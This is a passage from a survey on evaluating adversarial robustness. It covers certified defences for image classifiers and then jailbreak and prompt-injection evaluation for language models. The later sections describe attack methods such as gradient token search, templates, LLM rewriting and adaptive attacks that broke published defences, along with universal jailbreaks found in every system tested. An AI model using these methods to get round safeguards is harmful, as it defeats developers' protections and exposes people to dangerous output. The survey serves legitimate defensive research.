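The verifier gets M from a single run of the network. It can get K by multiplying together the constants of all the layers, but for an ordinary network the result is usually far too large. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million, which makes the certified radius close to zero. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a constant of at most 1.

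*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with K = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if K is known and small.

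### Randomised smoothing

Lipschitz networks need special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead start from any classifier that copes well with random noise. They make many copies of a picture, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classify all the copies and return the most common label. If this label has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer is the same for every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

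radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

Brau and colleagues derive the formula from a Lipschitz bound. Moving the picture by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. In the example, r/σ reaches 1.28 at a distance of 0.64, which is the shortest distance at which both values could reach zero and the two labels become equally likely. The argument holds for any base classifier and doesn't depend on its gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

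The main drawback is the amount of computation that sampling takes. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the evaluator estimates a cautious lower limit from the noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the label "cat", the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91. A hundred times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by only about 55%, and a small chance of error remains. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each picture, and reports certifying pictures nearly ten times faster.

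### The return of dimension

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Such a radius guarantees much less under ℓ∞, because changing every value by c gives a perturbation of length c√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

0.5 / √3,072 ≈ 0.009

or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255, compared with the usual budget of eight. For a 224×224 picture, the guarantee falls to a third of one step. An ordinary image file can't even store a change that small.

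More noise would give a larger radius, but it also hides the picture. Guaranteeing a CIFAR-10 picture against changes of up to eight brightness steps in every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.36, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. For a 224×224 picture, a guarantee against changes of just four steps would require a standard deviation of 4.7. No classifier is likely to give the right label 90% of the time under so much noise.

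*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 regions, and that researchers have tried other noise to certify other shapes. Three groups showed in 2020 that a different choice of noise doesn't remove the problem with ℓ∞:

- Blum and colleagues proved that any noise able to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must grow in proportion to √d on almost all the input values.
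- Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of noise drawn independently for each value, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- Yang and colleagues found the same rate for methods that use only how often each label wins under the noise.

These limits apply to a method of proof and don't imply that robust classifiers are impossible. A certificate that uses more information about the classifier may avoid them. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), for example, also measures how often the classifier predicts the label under a second kind of noise.

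### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one perturbation type. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, for example, gives no protection against the one-pixel shift described earlier.

A certificate also covers only the input it was calculated for. Certified accuracy on a large random test set is a good estimate for similar pictures, but each new picture needs its own certificate. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat well beyond its certified radius, the model may label it a dog, and that answer may have a certificate too.

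Finally, a proof about an ideal network may not hold for the program that runs it, because computers round numbers and programmers make mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable faults in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share of the test set. A common shortcut for calculating K also approaches the true value from below. If K is 1 and the program stops at 0.8, every radius it reports is 25% too large.

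The competition also produced faulty proofs. One set of 50 cases contained planted adversarial examples, yet the program NeuralSAT reported 12 of these cases as robust and CORA reported 18. On two networks for CIFAR-100, the program NNV reported 190 of 200 cases as robust, but α,β-CROWN had adversarial examples for 29 of the 200, so the two programs contradict each other on at least 19 cases. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

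Rounding made these disputes harder to settle, because some adversarial examples worked on one machine and failed on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of scores. Under the strict rules, NNV came first on CIFAR-100 and received no penalty. When the organisers allowed for a rounding difference of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's answers across the main benchmarks as wrong. They counted none of α,β-CROWN's answers as wrong under either set of rules.

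### Can certificates replace attacks?

Certification would end the cycle in which designers publish a defence and somebody breaks it a few months later. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue for it in *LipNeXt* on the grounds that models which look robust in current tests may fail against new attacks. A correct certificate holds against every attack of the type it covers, including those not yet invented. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a loss, a step size or a number of restarts, and the masked gradients and unsuitable losses described earlier can't produce a false proof.

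The argument against relying on certificates alone is that they still cover little and require large trade-offs. The table compares two Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt and BRONet (2025), using ℓ2 radii throughout.

| Data | Radius | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
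| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

These were the highest certified accuracies at these radii among the Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compared, but other kinds of certificate can do better. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier from 2019 certified a larger share of ImageNet pictures (49%) at a radius more than three times the smaller of these. But its guarantee is probabilistic, and it has to classify many noisy copies of each picture, while LipNeXt needs one run per picture.

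At a radius of 0.42, LipNeXt's guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers only about two brightness steps under ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for an adversarially trained network, and such figures usually allow ℓ∞ changes of eight steps. The two results involve different networks and budgets, so comparing them doesn't measure the gap for any single model. But a designer who wants to resist eight-step changes has to choose between a high accuracy that has been tested only with attacks and a guarantee for much smaller changes.

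Certified networks also lose a lot of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. The LipNeXt networks in the table have about two billion parameters, yet the better of the two labels only 57.0% of clean pictures correctly. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues tested is far smaller and labelled 76.1% correctly. Larger networks help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. More training data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the data added only about five points.

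A network's robustness is separate from how easy it is to certify. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network that is hard to fool but cannot practically be proved robust. Its certified accuracy could be close to zero, and attacks would provide the only useful evidence of its robustness. But a linear classifier is easy to certify even when its certified radii are tiny.

Attacks are still worth running on a certified model, because its true robustness may be higher than the proven figure and attacks put an upper bound on it. They also test the certifier, since a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate is wrong.

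## Evaluating defences of language models

Tests of image classifiers rely on a stated set of permitted changes and a clear definition of a wrong answer. Large language models answer in free text, and their evaluators often have neither. Much of the evaluators' work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email for the model to read. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were.

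Researchers have continued to break published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) fully or substantially broke twelve of them by adapting its attacks to each one. The designers of many of these defences had tested them on fixed sets of attack strings.

### No distance to replace ε

Researchers studying image classifiers limit the size of a perturbation because a large change to the picture could change the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to jailbreaks. Developers who want a model never to give instructions for making explosives want this to hold for every input, so the attacker does not have to stay close to an original input.

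Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write any input, and some also let her retrain the model. But some inputs don't seem to count as attacks. If a user types in a harmful passage and the model repeats it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues say there is no agreed standard for which inputs are valid attacks.

Without a defined set of inputs, a certificate has nothing to cover. Evaluators also lose a useful check on their attacks. An image attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited attacks on language models currently fail without considerable manual effort.

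Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a substitute for ε based on how unusual a text is. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The group counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens. For any eight tokens in a row, they then calculated

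perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

where p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities of each token after the first, given the one before it. If each probability is 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. The attacker must keep it below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

The strongest attack succeeded on an average of 89% of requests across ten models when there was no limit. The limit blocked most of the attack's inputs, but a version adapted to the limit still succeeded on 82% of requests. An evaluator who tried only the original version would have thought the limit was a strong defence.

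This limit is as exact as ε, but it measures how common the pairs of tokens are, not what the text means. It makes attacks easier to compare but doesn't determine which inputs a defender should worry about.

### Success as a judgement

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is harder than checking whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, because somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that even people find this hard without expert knowledge. Most evaluators use another language model as a judge, and many of these judges classify any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters its output with a model similar to the judge may also get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

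With an unreliable judge, measured robustness is no longer an upper bound, because the judge can also count harmless answers as successful attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. People labelled 6,642 answers from four models, all of which one judge had already flagged as harmful. They considered only about 22% of them harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the scores support this reading.)

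The study then tested other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. When the attacker sent requests unaltered, one common judge correctly classified about 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. Its accuracy on all answers would probably be higher, because the first judge had already removed most plain refusals, leaving the difficult cases.

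Even rare errors by a judge matter when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study generated up to 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, this attack will almost certainly appear to succeed against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Judges can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for one attempt per request:

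reported success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose the true success rate is 50% for each of two models. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

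Comparisons must also give each method the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and a reported success rate of 89%, while the other had one attempt and a reported rate of 31%. But a method that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so these figures don't show which method is better.

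Even the test requests may be unsuitable. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break the model developer's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Prompt injections are sometimes easier to score. If the attacker wants the model to send an unauthorised email, the evaluator can check whether it did.

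### Searching without small steps

An attacker who can choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible sequences. That is far too many to test, but far fewer than the permitted versions of one CIFAR-10 picture. The greater difficulty is that an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is a poor predictor of what replacing a token will do.

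Attacks therefore have to test many replacements by running the model. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known gradient-based attack uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens.

The attack also needs a score to maximise, but no formula measures harm, so attackers often use a substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. This substitute has the same fault as the inconsistent losses described earlier, because a model can agree and then write something harmless.

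The results of Boreiko and colleagues show that a gradient-based attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Without the perplexity limit, the attack succeeded on 10% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, while one that combined a fixed template with a search over tokens succeeded on 97%.

With images, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do. Rando and colleagues report the opposite for language models. In part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers succeeded every time. The human result combines the efforts of many competition participants, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. Automated attacks have also improved since then, as the results from *Claudini* showed.

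### Models that change between tests

Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, and the developers may update them without saying so. Anyone who repeats a test may then be testing a different model. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of transfer attacks that worked on several hosted models in 2023. Some of those models later resisted the attacks, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers made them more robust or just blocked the known attacks.

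The evaluator may also be testing filters she can't see, so she can't design an attack with full knowledge of the defence. If the judge is a hosted model, its verdicts can also change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded hosted models partly because developers update or withdraw them without notice, and partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods. Models that anyone can download don't change without notice, but results may still depend on the software used to run them, for example on how it splits text into tokens or rounds the model's parameters.

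### Narrower problems and stronger testers

Rando and colleagues still see value in attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can define it exactly. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, like the ℓp problems for images.

Schwinn and colleagues propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator can check for the key without a judge and knows that a successful input exists, as in the test with planted adversarial examples. But the test is useful only if inputs close to the trigger measurably affect the model. If only the exact trigger has any effect, as with a password, even an excellent attack will fail.

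The main objection is that progress on narrow problems may not carry over to real ones. Gilmer and colleagues raised it about ℓp limits in 2018. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge it and note that people found simple rewordings that got past most leading models after automated attacks had missed them. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who can't solve a carefully defined problem are unlikely to solve a vaguer one.

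Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences meant for real use with adaptive attacks, both automated and human. They want designers to try breaking their own defences by hand, give human testers full details, and make the defences easy for others to query. They distrust good results on fixed public sets of attacks, because defences with almost perfect scores on these sets were often among the easiest to break. They also checked their own successful attacks by hand instead of relying on an automated judge.

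Evaluators can also report how much effort each attack took. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. It keeps these separate because an attack that needs few queries may still need a lot of computation.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that defenders only need to ensure that attacks take more resources than realistic attackers have, as in ordinary computer security, and don't need perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept defences that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not ones that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

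Some evidence suggests that jailbreaking models now takes more effort. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

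Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each attack used. For each attack, they plotted the share of requests on which it had succeeded against the average number of operations used so far. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack had used, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half the requests, for each of two models from the same family.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
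| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

An evaluator who used only the gradient-based attack would conclude that the larger model took 20 times as much computation to attack, but an attacker with templates would need less than three times as much. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model rather than from a harder search. Even the gradient-based attack was quick, taking between 3 and 10 hours on one processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

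To show that a defence deters attackers, an evaluator must estimate the cost of the cheapest attack that works. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences, so the true costs may be lower than they measured. Estimating cost, like estimating robust accuracy, therefore requires strong attacks adapted to the defence.

The evaluator would also have to count the resources the attacker uses. On a hosted model, the developer does the computing, while the attacker spends money on queries, works on the attack and may lose accounts. The effort of finding an attack would have to be counted separately from the effort of reusing it. If an expert spends ten hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is 36 seconds of expert time per user.

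An average can also hide that some kinds of harmful answer are much easier to get than others. In one model with extra safety training, the effort needed for a successful template attack varied about fivefold between categories, and was far lower for cybercrime than for harassment. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted every success equally, but whether a defence deters attackers depends on what the answer is worth to them. A few hours of expert work might put off someone who wants an insulting joke, but not a group planning a biological attack.
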